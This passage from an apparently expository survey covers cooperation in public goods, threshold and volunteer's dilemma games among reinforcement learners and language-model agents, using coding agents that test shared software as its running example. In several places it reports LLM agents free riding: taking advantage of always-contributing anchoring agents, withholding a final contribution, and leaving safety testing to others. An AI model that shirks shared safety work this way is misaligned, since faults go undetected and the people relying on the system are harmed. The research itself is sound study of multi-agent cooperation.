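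Under this pattern, contributions also stop permanently if one agent free rides once by chance. Agents that keep exploring need a pattern that can recover from such lapses, such as win-stay, lose-shift, which Meylahn and Schäfer found in pairs of Q-learners.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* examines conditional cooperation among 2,500 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with between 1 and 12 neighbours. It chooses the same action towards all of them and receives the average payoff. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator gets −0.1. Defecting earns 0.1 more whatever the partner does, just as free riding earns a fixed amount more in the linear public goods game.

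The agents in that study kept a pair of estimates for each possible number of cooperating neighbours and followed an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.01. After two million rounds, agents were more likely to favour cooperation when a larger share of their neighbours had just cooperated. But with three or four neighbours, the average agent's estimates favoured defection no matter how many of them had cooperated, so the cooperation came from agents that differed from the average.

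Cooperation was highest when agents had about three neighbours. In scale-free networks, most agents have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Agents with four connections cooperated most in these networks, while the hubs, which saw the most, almost never cooperated.

The study attributes this peak to a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. With one neighbour, agents defected almost all the time. With three, they typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and then defected for about 15. With twelve, they cooperated for only one round at a time and switched often, as if they had not settled on a policy. An agent with twelve neighbours has 26 estimates to learn, compared with 8 for an agent with three. In large neighbourhoods, situations with many cooperators almost never occur, so agents get little practice in them.

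However, the experiment cannot show that information alone caused the decline, because the number of neighbours is also the number of partners. An agent with twelve neighbours usually has little influence on any of them, since each is reacting to twelve agents. It would therefore have less reason to cooperate even if all its estimates were perfect. A cleaner test would fix the number of partners and vary how many of them each agent can see. Faster learning did increase cooperation in large neighbourhoods, which gives some support to the learning explanation, so both causes may contribute.

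Another limitation is that the agents count their neighbours' last moves but not their own. When the count is the same, an agent can't distinguish a situation in which it cooperated from one in which it defected, even though its neighbours may react differently. Cooperation can still get a higher estimate if agents tend to repeat their actions, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and its neighbours may be responding to that. But this signal is less direct than in the four-player example, where the count includes the agent's own move.

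Developers of a larger team face a similar choice about how much detail to show. A coder that sees only how many of the other eight tested the system has 9 situations to distinguish, compared with 256 if it sees which of them tested. The extra detail would let it respond to individual free riders, but a simple Q-learner would need far more experience to use it.

People appear to contribute slightly more when they can see individual contributions. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) compared 122 treatments from 71 published studies of linear public goods games. Contributions were about 6 percentage points higher when participants could see what each group member had contributed, after allowing for the return on their own contributions, group size and other kinds of feedback. Seeing only the group's total or average made almost no difference. Individual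 figures make free riders easier to spot and let cooperative people show that they are contributing.

### Public and anonymous contributions among language models

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with language models in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Ten agents played ten rounds with r = 3, so m was 0.3. After each round, agents saw every individual contribution in the public condition and only the group average in the anonymous condition. Each group used one of three models: GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

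The researchers also varied whether the agents knew when the game would end and whether the group included zero, one or two "anchoring agents", simple programs that always contributed everything. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 108 games. Agents chose what share of their wealth to contribute and carried their earnings into the next round. If everyone contributed everything, the group's wealth would triple each round.

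Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth. In the statistical model's baseline, which used DeepSeek-V3, they then fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Making contributions public raised this trend by an estimated 3.1 points per round, almost exactly offsetting the decline. One anchoring agent raised it by an estimated 2.9 points, and two raised it by 4.3 points, enough to make contributions increase over time.

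GPT-4.1 started about 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, but its contributions fell faster when there were no anchoring agents. Gemini-2.5-Flash's trend was 4.4 points per round more positive than DeepSeek-V3's. These differences are similar to or larger than the effect of visibility, so a developer could not assume that public records would stabilise contributions for every model.

Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of the public condition to social pressure. But agents in that condition could see what others contributed and also knew that others could see their own contributions. An agent might have contributed more to protect its reputation, or it might have responded to the individual contributions it saw. Separating these explanations would require a condition in which some agents observe without being observed. Experiments with people have the same problem when the whole group can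 see what each person contributed.

After the tenth round, each agent played a single round that its instructions described as being with nine new strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4.1 of 10 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash more, and GPT-4.1 very little. Having played with anchoring agents earlier made no significant difference overall to these contributions. The exception was GPT-4.1 after public games with two anchoring agents, where the estimated interaction was 2.14 tokens.

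Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with local conditions instead of adopting a norm of contributing. This is reasonable, but the test also removed most of the agents' memory and any future rounds in which others could respond. A conditional cooperator might well contribute less to strangers it knew nothing about.

### Others' payoffs

An agent that can see another agent's payoff can compare it with its own from the same round. An agent that learns only from its own rewards has to compare different rounds, and its estimates become outdated because the others may have behaved differently in each. Comparing payoffs within a round avoids this error but introduces another.

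Every agent gets the same amount from the pot, so the gap between two agents' payoffs equals the gap between their contributions. In the four-player game, a lone free rider ends up 10 ahead of each contributor. This gap overstates the advantage of free riding. A contributor that switches to free riding gains only 6, because its switch also shrinks the pot.

The payoff gap between free riders and contributors exaggerates the gain from free riding more when m is high. At m = 0.9, an agent that stops contributing gains 0.1 per unit, but free riders earn 1 more per unit than contributors. At m = 1.1, contributing increases an agent's own payoff, yet free riders in the same group still earn more than contributors. When payoffs are visible, an agent that copies the highest earner will therefore learn to free ride, even in games with no dilemma, where free riding makes it worse off.

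A stateless Q-learner would not react to a display of other agents' payoffs, because its learning rule doesn't use them. To make it react, the developer would have to include those payoffs in its reward or state, or let it copy other agents. Language models can react without these changes, since any figures in their instructions can affect their choices.

People seem to contribute less when they can see each group member's earnings. Fiala and Suetens found that contributions were about 12 percentage points lower in this case, and 17 to 18 points lower in games with an own return below 0.7. They suggest this may be because people imitate the highest earner, think more about money, or lose motivation when they notice how unequal the outcomes are.

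These figures come from comparing different experiments, and only about 11% of the treatments showed each group member's earnings. Without adjustments, average contributions were 35% and 41%, a difference of 6 points. Fiala and Suetens also found almost no effect from seeing one's own earnings, unlike Burton-Chellew and Guérin. The Lausanne experiment is better evidence on that point because it assigned feedback at random within one design. In the comparison across experiments, 87% of the treatments showed people their own earnings, which left few treatments without that information.

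Nikiforakis compared the two kinds of feedback in *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*. Forty-eight people played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with an endowment of 20, and each person got back 0.4 of every unit they contributed. After each round, half of the groups saw each member's contribution and the others saw each member's earnings. Participants could then pay to reduce another member's income. They could calculate contributions from earnings and vice versa, so both displays gave the same information.

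Contributions stayed at around 50% of the endowment in the groups that saw contributions, but fell steadily after the second round in the groups that saw earnings. Two groups, one of each type, started with similar contributions and punished by similar amounts in the first two rounds. By the third round, the group that saw contributions averaged the full 20, and all four members still contributed everything at the end. The group that saw earnings averaged 12.25 in the third round and 0.5 in the last.

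The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six groups of each type. People who saw earnings were also somewhat less likely to punish, which accounts for part of the decline. A later version of the study, *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (2010), again reports significantly less cooperation when people see their peers' earnings, although the incentives are unchanged.

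*Ignorance is not always Bliss* reports that contributions declined more slowly when people received information about individual contributions and earnings as well as the group's total. The people most inclined to contribute imitated the highest contributor more often, and preferred to look up contributions rather than earnings. This could fit with the experiments that found more feedback harmful if the benefit of seeing contributions outweighed the harm of seeing earnings.

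The display may matter to a person or a language model that knows the rules because it makes one comparison easier than another. A simple learner that doesn't know the payoff formula gets different information from each of the two displays. In both cases, a developer who wants to discourage free riding has a reason to show agents which of them tested the system rather than which has the highest score.

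### Agents that dislike unequal payoffs

Payoff information can also increase contributions if agents are built to care about it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model of human fairness from economics and added it to learning agents. In its basic form, an agent's utility is

own payoff − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which others are behind)

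Both averages include all the other agents, counting as zero any agent that is not ahead (for the a term) or not behind (for the b term). The researchers compare the a term to envy and the b term to guilt.

In the linear game, a free rider is ahead of every contributor. If all the others contribute fully, guilt makes contributing worthwhile when b is above 1 − m. If only a share f of the others contribute and the rest give nothing, the agent does better by contributing when

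m − 1 + b × f − a × (1 − f) > 0

This also produces conditional cooperation. In the four-player game with b = 1 and no envy, an agent contributes if at least two of the other three do. If it also has an envy weight of 1, it contributes only if all three do, because contributing alongside a free rider would give it a lower payoff than the free rider.

Hughes and colleagues used more complicated games, in which agents had to learn how to move around a map as well as what to do there. In Cleanup, five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a separate part of the map and stops apples from growing, so an agent has to leave the apples to clean it up. The agents learned by an actor-critic method. They could also fine each other, which reduced the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and that of the agent receiving it by 50.

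Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to solve this problem. When all five agents had the guilt term, groups found solutions in which two agents regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste and the group collected many more apples. An agent with the guilt term that is ahead of the others can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, because cleaning produces more apples for the others to eat.

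The agents needed payoff information for this, so Hughes and colleagues let each one observe a running total of every player's recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal, which suggests that guilt helped by giving agents an immediate reason to do something whose benefits arrive later. The benefits of safety testing are often delayed too, because a missed fault may not cause harm until long after the project is finished.

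Envy did not help in Cleanup, because an envious agent can fine free riders, but agents don't learn to clean by being fined. In a second game, Harvest, agents only had to refrain from picking too many apples. There, a single envious agent could keep the group from exhausting the supply, though a lot was lost to fines. Testing a system is more like Cleanup, since it requires agents to act.

Other agents can exploit those with the guilt term. Hughes and colleagues found that the term succeeded only when a large proportion of agents had it. A developer can arrange this if it trains the whole team, but not if its agents work alongside other companies' agents.

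Zhang, Li and colleagues (*SA-IGA*, 2018) tried to reduce this risk by letting each agent's concern for the group change with experience. Each agent maximises a mixture of its own payoff and the group's average payoff, with a weight w on the average. The weight rises when the agent earns more than the average and falls when it earns less, so an agent that keeps losing out to free riders becomes more selfish.

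In the linear game, such an agent increases its contribution when its weight w is above (1 − m) / (1 − 1/N), which is 0.8 in the four-player game. Identical agents that start below this level all reduce their contributions. Because they still earn the same as each other, nothing raises their weights, and the group ends up free riding. The researchers analysed only games with two players and two actions. In simulations, a practical version playing against itself achieved higher total payoffs than an earlier method, and it settled on self-interested play against selfish opponents.

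### Others' learning rules

An agent that knows how the others learn can predict how their behaviour will change. It can then, for example, respond to their predicted behaviour instead of their current behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier two-player method that does this and helped agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In the linear game, everyone free rides at the Nash equilibrium, and better predictions alone do not change which action gives an agent the highest payoff.

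In opponent shaping, an agent also considers how its own behaviour will affect what the others learn. The best-known early method is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats the other players' policies as fixed when it updates its own, whereas a LOLA agent assumes that each of the others is about to take a learning step and accounts for how its own policy will affect that step.

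With two agents i and j that contribute with probabilities x_i and x_j, this adds a term to agent i's update:

(effect of x_j on i's payoff) × (effect of x_i on j's next learning step)

In the single-round linear game, the first factor is m. The second factor is zero because contributing changes agent j's payoff by m − 1 regardless of what agent i does. Agent i therefore cannot change the direction in which j learns, so shaping has no effect if j's estimates are up to date. A learner with outdated estimates is a partial exception, because those estimates depend on what the others were doing when it last tried each action.

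Shaping becomes possible when agents see and remember contributions. Suppose that each of agent j's partners is more likely to contribute by an amount p after j has contributed. Counting only the current round and the next, j's gain per unit contributed is

m − 1 + γ × m × p × (number of partners that respond)

For two agents with m = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, contributing becomes profitable when p is above about 0.74. In the team of nine with m = 0.2, a single agent cannot make contributing profitable even by setting p to 1, because the gain would still be −0.62. At least five of the eight partners would have to respond, and even if all eight did, each would need a p above about 0.56. This may help explain why early work on shaping focused on pairs. Hughes and colleagues cited LOLA among several approaches that had not yet produced robust cooperation with more than two players.

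Knowing another agent's rule can also lower contributions. If a coding agent works out that a colleague will test the system no matter what, it has no reason to test it too. Hu and colleagues used anchoring agents of this kind, which contributed everything regardless of what the others did. In each round, the language models also predicted the others' average contribution, so the researchers could separate what an agent expected from what it chose to do.

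With more anchoring agents in the group, the models underestimated the others' contributions by more (an estimated effect of about 5 percentage points of wealth) and contributed less relative to their own predictions (about 4 percentage points). Total contributions were better sustained over time, partly because the anchoring agents improved the conditions to which the others responded, but the models also took advantage of the anchoring agents. GPT-4.1 was again an exception in public games with two anchoring agents, where it contributed more than it expected the others to contribute.

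## Group size and the way separate efforts combine

Opponent shaping gets harder as a team grows, because each agent has less influence over the rest. In the linear game, whether larger groups cooperate less depends on how each agent's own return changes as the group grows.

Suppose a tenth agent joins the team that builds the sepsis software. In the running example, a unit of testing adds 0.2 to every agent's score. If the new agent also gets 0.2, m stays at 0.2 and r rises from 1.8 to 2. A safer system often works like this, since one agent's benefit doesn't reduce what the others get. But if the developer pays a bonus of 1.8 for each unit of testing and splits it equally, the tenth agent reduces m to 0.18.

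### Own return and group size

The resting point for own-reward learners, x = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − m)/T)), contains m but not N. Adding agents therefore changes the predicted contribution rate only if it changes m. The table compares the case where m changes with the case where it stays fixed, at T = 0.5 and starting from a group of four with r = 3.

| Agents | m if r stays at 3 | Contribution rate | r if m stays at 0.75 | Contribution rate |
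|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 38% | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 20% | 7.5 | 38% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 14% | 22.5 | 38% |

With r fixed, the contribution rate approaches 12% as the group grows. An agent that got nothing back from contributing would still contribute that often, because its choices are partly random. At T = 0.1, such an agent would contribute only about 0.005% of the time.

With m fixed, the rate stays the same in larger groups, but free riding does more damage. Each unit an agent withholds causes a net loss of 2 units in a group of 4 and 21.5 units in a group of 30.

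The formula uses average rewards, so it ignores how hard it is for an agent to detect the effect of its own choice. At m = 0.4, an agent gains 0.6 by withholding a unit, whatever the group size. The other agents' choices can change its reward by up to 1.2 in a group of four and up to 11.6 in a group of thirty. Slow learners average out this variation, but fast learners may not, so their contributions could depend on N even when m stays the same. The simulations in which Mintz and Fu found contributions of 85% all used five agents, so they don't show whether outdated estimates matter more or less in larger groups.

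### Group size in experiments with people

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from that of own return by running groups of 4 and 10 people with own returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Groups of 4 with an own return of 0.75 and groups of 10 with an own return of 0.3 both have r = 3, but the larger groups contributed less. When the own return was the same, the larger groups contributed more at 0.3 and did not contribute less at 0.75.

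*Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the experiment to groups of 40 and 100. These groups also contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when the own return was 0.3.

The resting-point formula predicts the drop in contributions as groups grow at a fixed r, but not the higher contributions of large groups at a fixed m. Concern for others may explain the higher contributions. At m = 0.3, a contributed unit produces 1.2 units in total for a group of 4 and 30 units for a group of 100, so a person who cares about the group has more reason to give in the larger one. An own-reward learner does not have this motive. People in large groups may also find it harder to learn from their earnings that contributing costs them money, and learning agents could have the same difficulty.

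### Group size in experiments with language models

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided querying hundreds of models in every round by having each model write its strategy in advance, first in words and then as a program. Half of the instructions asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the player. For each game, the researchers collected 512 programs of each type from each of three models.

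They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two types of instruction. Users whose programs earned little tended to copy users whose programs earned more. In a public goods game with r = 2, welfare ended at 65% of the possible range in groups of 4 and at 4% in groups of 64. These percentages are also the shares of players who contributed, since each contribution adds the same amount to total welfare.

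With r fixed at 2, m falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the drop from 65% to 4% does not isolate the effect of group size. Willis and colleagues point out that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperative programs, which then earn enough for other users to copy them. If 40% of users chose cooperative instructions, about 1 in 39 random groups of 4 would contain only such users, while practically no groups of 64 would.

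Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, kept m at 0.4 while varying group size. After each round, they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, and included the answers in that agent's later instructions. In their main experiment, with groups of four, these questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of 10, depending on the model.

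With three smaller models, Muralidharan and colleagues found no clear difference in the benefit of their questions between groups of 3, 4 and 6. The benefit was 0.62 points lower in groups of 8 than in matched groups of 4, which suggests that a remedy may weaken in larger groups. They do not report how much groups of each size contributed, so their experiment does not test the effect of group size itself.

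They also increased the population from 12 to 20 agents while keeping groups at four. The questions then raised contributions by about 1.3 points at every population size. A developer can thus add agents to a system without enlarging the group that shares each benefit.

In a game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), four players share a local pot that doubles contributions, and ten players share a wider pot that multiplies them by 1.5. A player gets back 0.5 of each unit put in the local pot but only 0.15 of each unit put in the wider one. Small subteams could similarly share the rewards for checking their own modules, but this doesn't help with tests of the assembled system, which benefit everyone.

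### Sum: testing the assembled system

In testing, the agents' efforts roughly add up. Two agents that each run 50 patient records cover as much as one agent that runs 100, provided they choose different records. Efforts also add up in the linear game, but group size has a different effect when returns diminish. In Varian's model, adding identical agents leaves the total effort they choose unchanged, while the total that would be best for the group increases.

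For example, suppose each agent values a working system at 10, each unit of effort costs 1, and the system fails with probability exp(−total effort). An agent working alone adds effort until any more would cost more than the expected loss it prevents. It stops at about 2.3 units, when the probability of failure is 10%.

Nine agents also stop at 10%, because each still counts only its own loss. If they counted all nine losses, they would continue until the probability fell to about 1.1%, which takes 4.5 units. A team of thirty should reduce the probability to 0.33%, but it also stops at 10%.

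Average effort falls from 2.3 units with one agent to about 0.26 with nine, but the system is as reliable as before. Someone who measured only average contributions would wrongly conclude that cooperation had collapsed. However, the gap between the actual and the best level of testing widens as the group grows.

If agents' testing costs differ, adding agents can even make the system more reliable. One agent then does all the testing, and a larger team is more likely to include an agent with a low cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in the same example, the average probability of failure is 8.3% with two agents and 6% with nine.

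These results assume that a colleague's testing is worth as much to an agent as its own. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) allows a different value for each pair of agents. Suppose a unit of a colleague's testing is worth 0.2 units of an agent's own, perhaps because the colleague mostly tests functions that the agent's module doesn't use. Nine identical agents then each put in about 0.89 units instead of 0.26. They free ride less because their colleagues' work is a poorer substitute for their own.

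### Weakest link: every module has to be right

If a bug in any module can bring down the whole system, reliability depends on the least careful coder. If each of 20 agents does its part 95% of the time, all 20 do so only 36% of the time. With eight agents, the figure is 66%. For all 20 to do their parts 90% of the time, each would have to do its part 99.5% of the time.

When efforts add up, an agent has less incentive to work hard if its colleagues do more, but in a weakest-link system its care does more good when the others are careful too, and none if someone else has already introduced a fatal bug. Naghizadeh and Liu describe a similar pattern in computer security when an attacker picks the least protected target.

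Varian finds a range of equilibria in this case. Each agent matches the others' effort, up to the level where more would not be worth the cost to that agent. If the agents are identical, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. If they differ, the agent with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the limit, and a larger team is more likely to include an agent with high costs. With costs between 0.5 and 1.5 as before, the average probability of failure in the best equilibrium is 11.7% for two agents and 14% for nine.

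Adding agents tends to help when the outcome depends on the sum of their efforts and to hurt when it depends on the weakest effort. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers.

Own-reward learners may also fail to reach the best equilibrium. Suppose doing its part costs an agent 1, and every agent receives 10 if all N do theirs. If each of the others does its part with probability x, an agent's average gain from doing its own is

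10 × x^(N − 1) − 1

At x = 0.5, the gain is 0.25 in a group of four and −0.375 in a group of five. If the gain replaces m − 1 in the earlier learning equation, again with T = 0.5, agents that start by choosing at random end up doing their part almost always in groups of up to four, but only 12% of the time in groups of five or more.

Group size has this effect because an agent's effort is wasted more often when it depends on more colleagues. The cause is not a smaller share of the benefit, since each agent receives 10 in every case. Larger groups can still succeed if their agents do their part often enough at the start. Nine agents that begin above about 80% also learn to do their part almost always, so a developer might train agents in small teams before combining them.

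### Threshold: enough agents have to act

Some safety measures work only if enough agents take part. For example, a developer might halt a release only if at least five of nine agents report a fault. An agent's report then changes the outcome only if exactly four others report, because with fewer the release still goes ahead, and with more it would be halted anyway.

Willis and colleagues ran a threshold game in which every player received 2 units if at least half of them gave up 1 unit each. This benefit was the same at every group size. But if the others each contribute half the time, the probability that one player's contribution decides the outcome is 37.5% in a group of 4, 9.9% in a group of 64 and 5% in a group of 256. The average gain from contributing is therefore 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1 units, which is less than the 1 unit the player gives up.

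After the simulated users had copied one another, welfare was 57% of the possible range in groups of 4 and 23% in groups of 64. If nobody contributed, it would be 14% and 24%, so the groups of 64 did about as badly as if everyone had kept their unit. A shrinking share of the benefit can't explain this. Welfare is above zero without contributions because the worst outcome is to miss the threshold by one, when almost half of the players have contributed for nothing.

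Threshold games usually have several equilibria. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents 40 units each and let each agent contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, all six lost their remaining units with probability p.

For any p below 1, the group is in equilibrium if nobody contributes. It is also in equilibrium if the pool reaches exactly 120 and no agent contributes more than p × 40. This second type of equilibrium exists only if p is at least 0.5, and it includes the case where everyone contributes 20. At p = 0.9, both outcomes are stable, so incentives alone don't determine which one the group reaches. In an earlier experiment with people under these rules, half the groups met the target when p was 0.9, but no group did when p was 0.1.

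An equal split that exactly meets the target has no margin for error. Groups of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When the researchers replaced one of the six agents with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B often contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to contribute a little more than necessary, could make up the shortfall.

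Huynh and colleagues always used six agents. If everyone aims for the exact target, each agent's last payment is essential, as in a weakest-link system. If each agent independently skips that payment 5% of the time, six agents succeed in 74% of games and twenty in 36%. A larger group would therefore need a bigger reserve to be as reliable. For the same reason, the developer of the nine reporting agents should not count on exactly five reports.

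Coordination can get harder as groups grow, even when nobody gains by free riding. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players try to make their guesses add up to a target and receive feedback only on the group as a whole. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the models.

Some people kept the same guess for an entire game, so fewer players had to adjust. This was more common in larger groups. None of the language-model agents did this, and many kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target. A team of agents could have the same difficulty dividing up tests if they all respond to each report of a gap in coverage.

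Critical mass is a related problem, in which an effort grows only after enough agents have joined. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, using an early deep-learning experiment with 24 agents. Each agent had its own neural network and learned from its own rewards. The agents ate berries of five colours and could replant unripe berries in a different colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour, so everyone benefited from a single colour, but replanting took time away from eating.

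When all 24 agents preferred the same colour, they stopped replanting once about 58% of the berries were that colour. Everyone would have gained from more replanting, but each agent did better by eating and leaving the work to others.

When Köster and colleagues divided the agents into four equal groups with different favourite colours, the groups also undid one another's work and ate fewer berries. The researchers then varied the size of the largest group. The agents did little to spread the most common colour until that group exceeded a certain size, above which their contributions could jump to the level needed for the 58%. Some runs with a large group still failed.

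This experiment always used 24 agents, so it shows the effect of how many agents want the same thing, but not the effect of the total number. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, two of the smaller groups eventually learned to plant the largest group's colour. Agents that have to adopt a common format for fault reports might behave similarly, since a format becomes useful only when enough of them use it.

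### Best shot: one report is enough

Reporting a fault is often a best-shot problem, because one clear report can protect everyone. In Varian's model, a single agent again does the work. But similar agents that decide at the same time may not know which of them will act. They face the volunteer's dilemma, in which every agent receives a benefit b if at least one acts, and each agent that acts loses a smaller amount c.

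An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. If each of the others acts with probability p, an agent that doesn't act gets b unless all N − 1 of the others also fail to act. Its average payoff is

b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)]

In an equilibrium where everyone acts with the same probability, the two choices must have equal payoffs, because otherwise every agent would prefer one of them. Setting them equal gives

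(1 − p)^(N − 1) = c/b

so each agent acts with probability

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

The probability that none of the N agents acts is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). The table shows the results for c/b = 0.1.

| Agents | Each agent acts | Nobody acts | Average number that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 9 | 25% | 7.5% | 2.3 |
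| 20 | 11% | 8.9% | 2.3 |

A single agent would always report the fault. With nine agents, the fault goes unreported 7.5% of the time, and this rate approaches 10% as the group grows. Effort is also wasted, since more than two agents report on average when one report would be enough. Adding agents doesn't raise their average payoff, which is b − c in every row.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that both predictions, fewer individual contributions and a lower chance that anyone contributes, hold in many variations of the game. They may not hold if effort makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, for example when an agent tests for a fault but could miss it.

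Suppose a test costs a tenth of the benefit but finds the fault only half the time. A single agent always tests and misses the fault 50% of the time. In groups of two or three, every agent still tests, and the group's miss rate falls to 25% and 12.5% respectively. With four agents, each tests 83% of the time and the group misses the fault 11.7% of the time. With nine, each tests only 36% of the time and the miss rate rises to 16.4%. In this example, a small team is safer than a single tester, but adding agents beyond four makes the system less safe.

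Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, makes the same general point about organisations. Assigning several people to an operation that any one of them could complete is meant to make it more reliable, but free riding can make it less reliable.

The volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which exactly one agent acts, as *Coopshift* (2026) points out for a three-player version. These equilibria are better for the group because they avoid both missed faults and duplicate reports. But it is hard to settle which agent will act, since each would rather another did.

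Agents that each learn from their own reward could, by chance, settle into an arrangement where one acts far more often than the rest. With b = 10, c = 1 and T = 0.5, the averaged learning equation has more than one stable resting point for nine agents. If all nine start alike, each ends up acting about 30% of the time, and nobody acts in about 4% of rounds. If one starts out acting far more often than the rest, it can end up acting 99% of the time while the others act about 13% of the time, which leaves only about 0.3% of rounds where nobody acts. Naming one agent as the reporter can therefore be more effective than asking all nine to watch for faults, if its reward still makes reporting worthwhile.

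Researchers have begun to use the volunteer's dilemma to test language models. *Coopshift* varies the cost of volunteering from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit. With three players, the formula predicts that nobody will volunteer in 4% of rounds at the lowest cost and 82% at the highest. *M3-BENCH* (2026) uses the game to study "responsibility diffusion", with five players, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3. In equilibrium, each player would volunteer 22% of the time, and nobody would volunteer in 29% of rounds. Each test uses only one group size, so neither can show whether language models volunteer less in larger groups.

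The rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) work for any number of players. A volunteer gets $0, a player who leaves it to someone else gets $1, and everyone gets −$5 if nobody volunteers. The benefit of having someone else volunteer is therefore $6, and the cost of volunteering is $1. With these values, the formula predicts that nobody volunteers 3% of the time with two players and 13% of the time with nine. Testing the models at both group sizes with the same payoffs would show whether larger groups fail more often, as the formula predicts, or less often, as they would if each model volunteered at a fixed rate.

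## How learning agents differ from evolutionary models of human cooperation

Much of the theory of human cooperation uses models in which individuals copy or inherit the tendency to contribute or free ride, rather than learning it from experience. In these models, behaviours that earn more become more common. Some of the results also hold for AI agents that learn from their own rewards, but others depend on copying.

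### How an evolutionary model runs

An evolutionary model starts with a population of simple players, each with a fixed behaviour such as always contributing. The players form groups, play the game and collect payoffs. Some then switch to the behaviour of a player who earned more, and a few switch at random, which modellers call mutation. After many repetitions, the modeller records what share of the population contributes.

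Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction groups*, describes a typical version in which the players sit on a grid. Each player adds up its payoffs from the games it played with its neighbours, picks one neighbour and decides whether to copy it. The decision follows the Fermi rule:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / κ))

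The parameter κ is the amount of noise in a player's decision to copy a neighbour. As κ approaches zero, a player always copies a neighbour that earned more and never copies one that earned less. When κ is very large, the player copies a neighbour about half the time, whatever either of them earned.

The Fermi rule has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with κ in place of T, but it compares the payoffs of two players, while a Q-learner compares its own estimates for two actions.

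A Moran process replaces copying with birth and death. In the version Mintz and Fu use, each agent has a small chance of dying in every round, and another agent's offspring takes its place. An agent's chance of being the parent is proportional to exp(β × average payoff), where β sets the strength of selection. Suppose four of five agents contribute at m = 0.9, so that each contributor earns 2.6 and the free rider 3.6. If a contributor dies and β = 1, the free rider has a 48% chance of being the parent, compared with 25% if payoffs did not matter.

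### What copying predicts for the linear game

A population is well mixed if any player is equally likely to end up in a group with any other. Suppose a population of Z players forms random groups of N to play the linear game, and each player contributes either one unit or nothing. A contributor gets back m from its own unit, but it has slightly fewer contributors among its potential partners than a free rider does, because it cannot be its own partner. On average, the contributor's payoff minus the free rider's is

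m × (Z − N)/(Z − 1) − 1

In a very large population, this is close to m − 1, the same difference that an own-reward learner faces. If x is the share of players who contribute, the standard equation for its change is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(m − 1)

In the replicator equation, a behaviour spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The Fermi rule changes the speed of this process but not its direction. When m is below 1, the share of contributors falls towards zero from any starting level below 100%. At m = 0.4, it falls from 50% to 1% in about 8 units of time, and at m = 0.9 the same fall takes 46.

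A population of only contributors would also stay as it is, but a single mutant free rider would earn more and its behaviour would spread. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* cites the general rule that a stable resting point of the replicator equation is always a Nash equilibrium. In the linear game with m below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to free ride.

The prediction changes if the group is the whole population, as in a permanent team of nine agents. Then Z = N and the difference is −1 for any m, so copying favours free riding even when contributing would raise an agent's own payoff. With groups of five, copying favours contributing only if m is above 1.8 in a population of ten, or above 1.04 in a population of 100. For an own-reward learner the threshold is always 1, so copying and learning favour the same behaviour in a large mixed population but can favour opposite behaviours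 within one team.

### Selection between actions inside one agent

The averaged equation for a Boltzmann Q-learner in the linear game was

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[m − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

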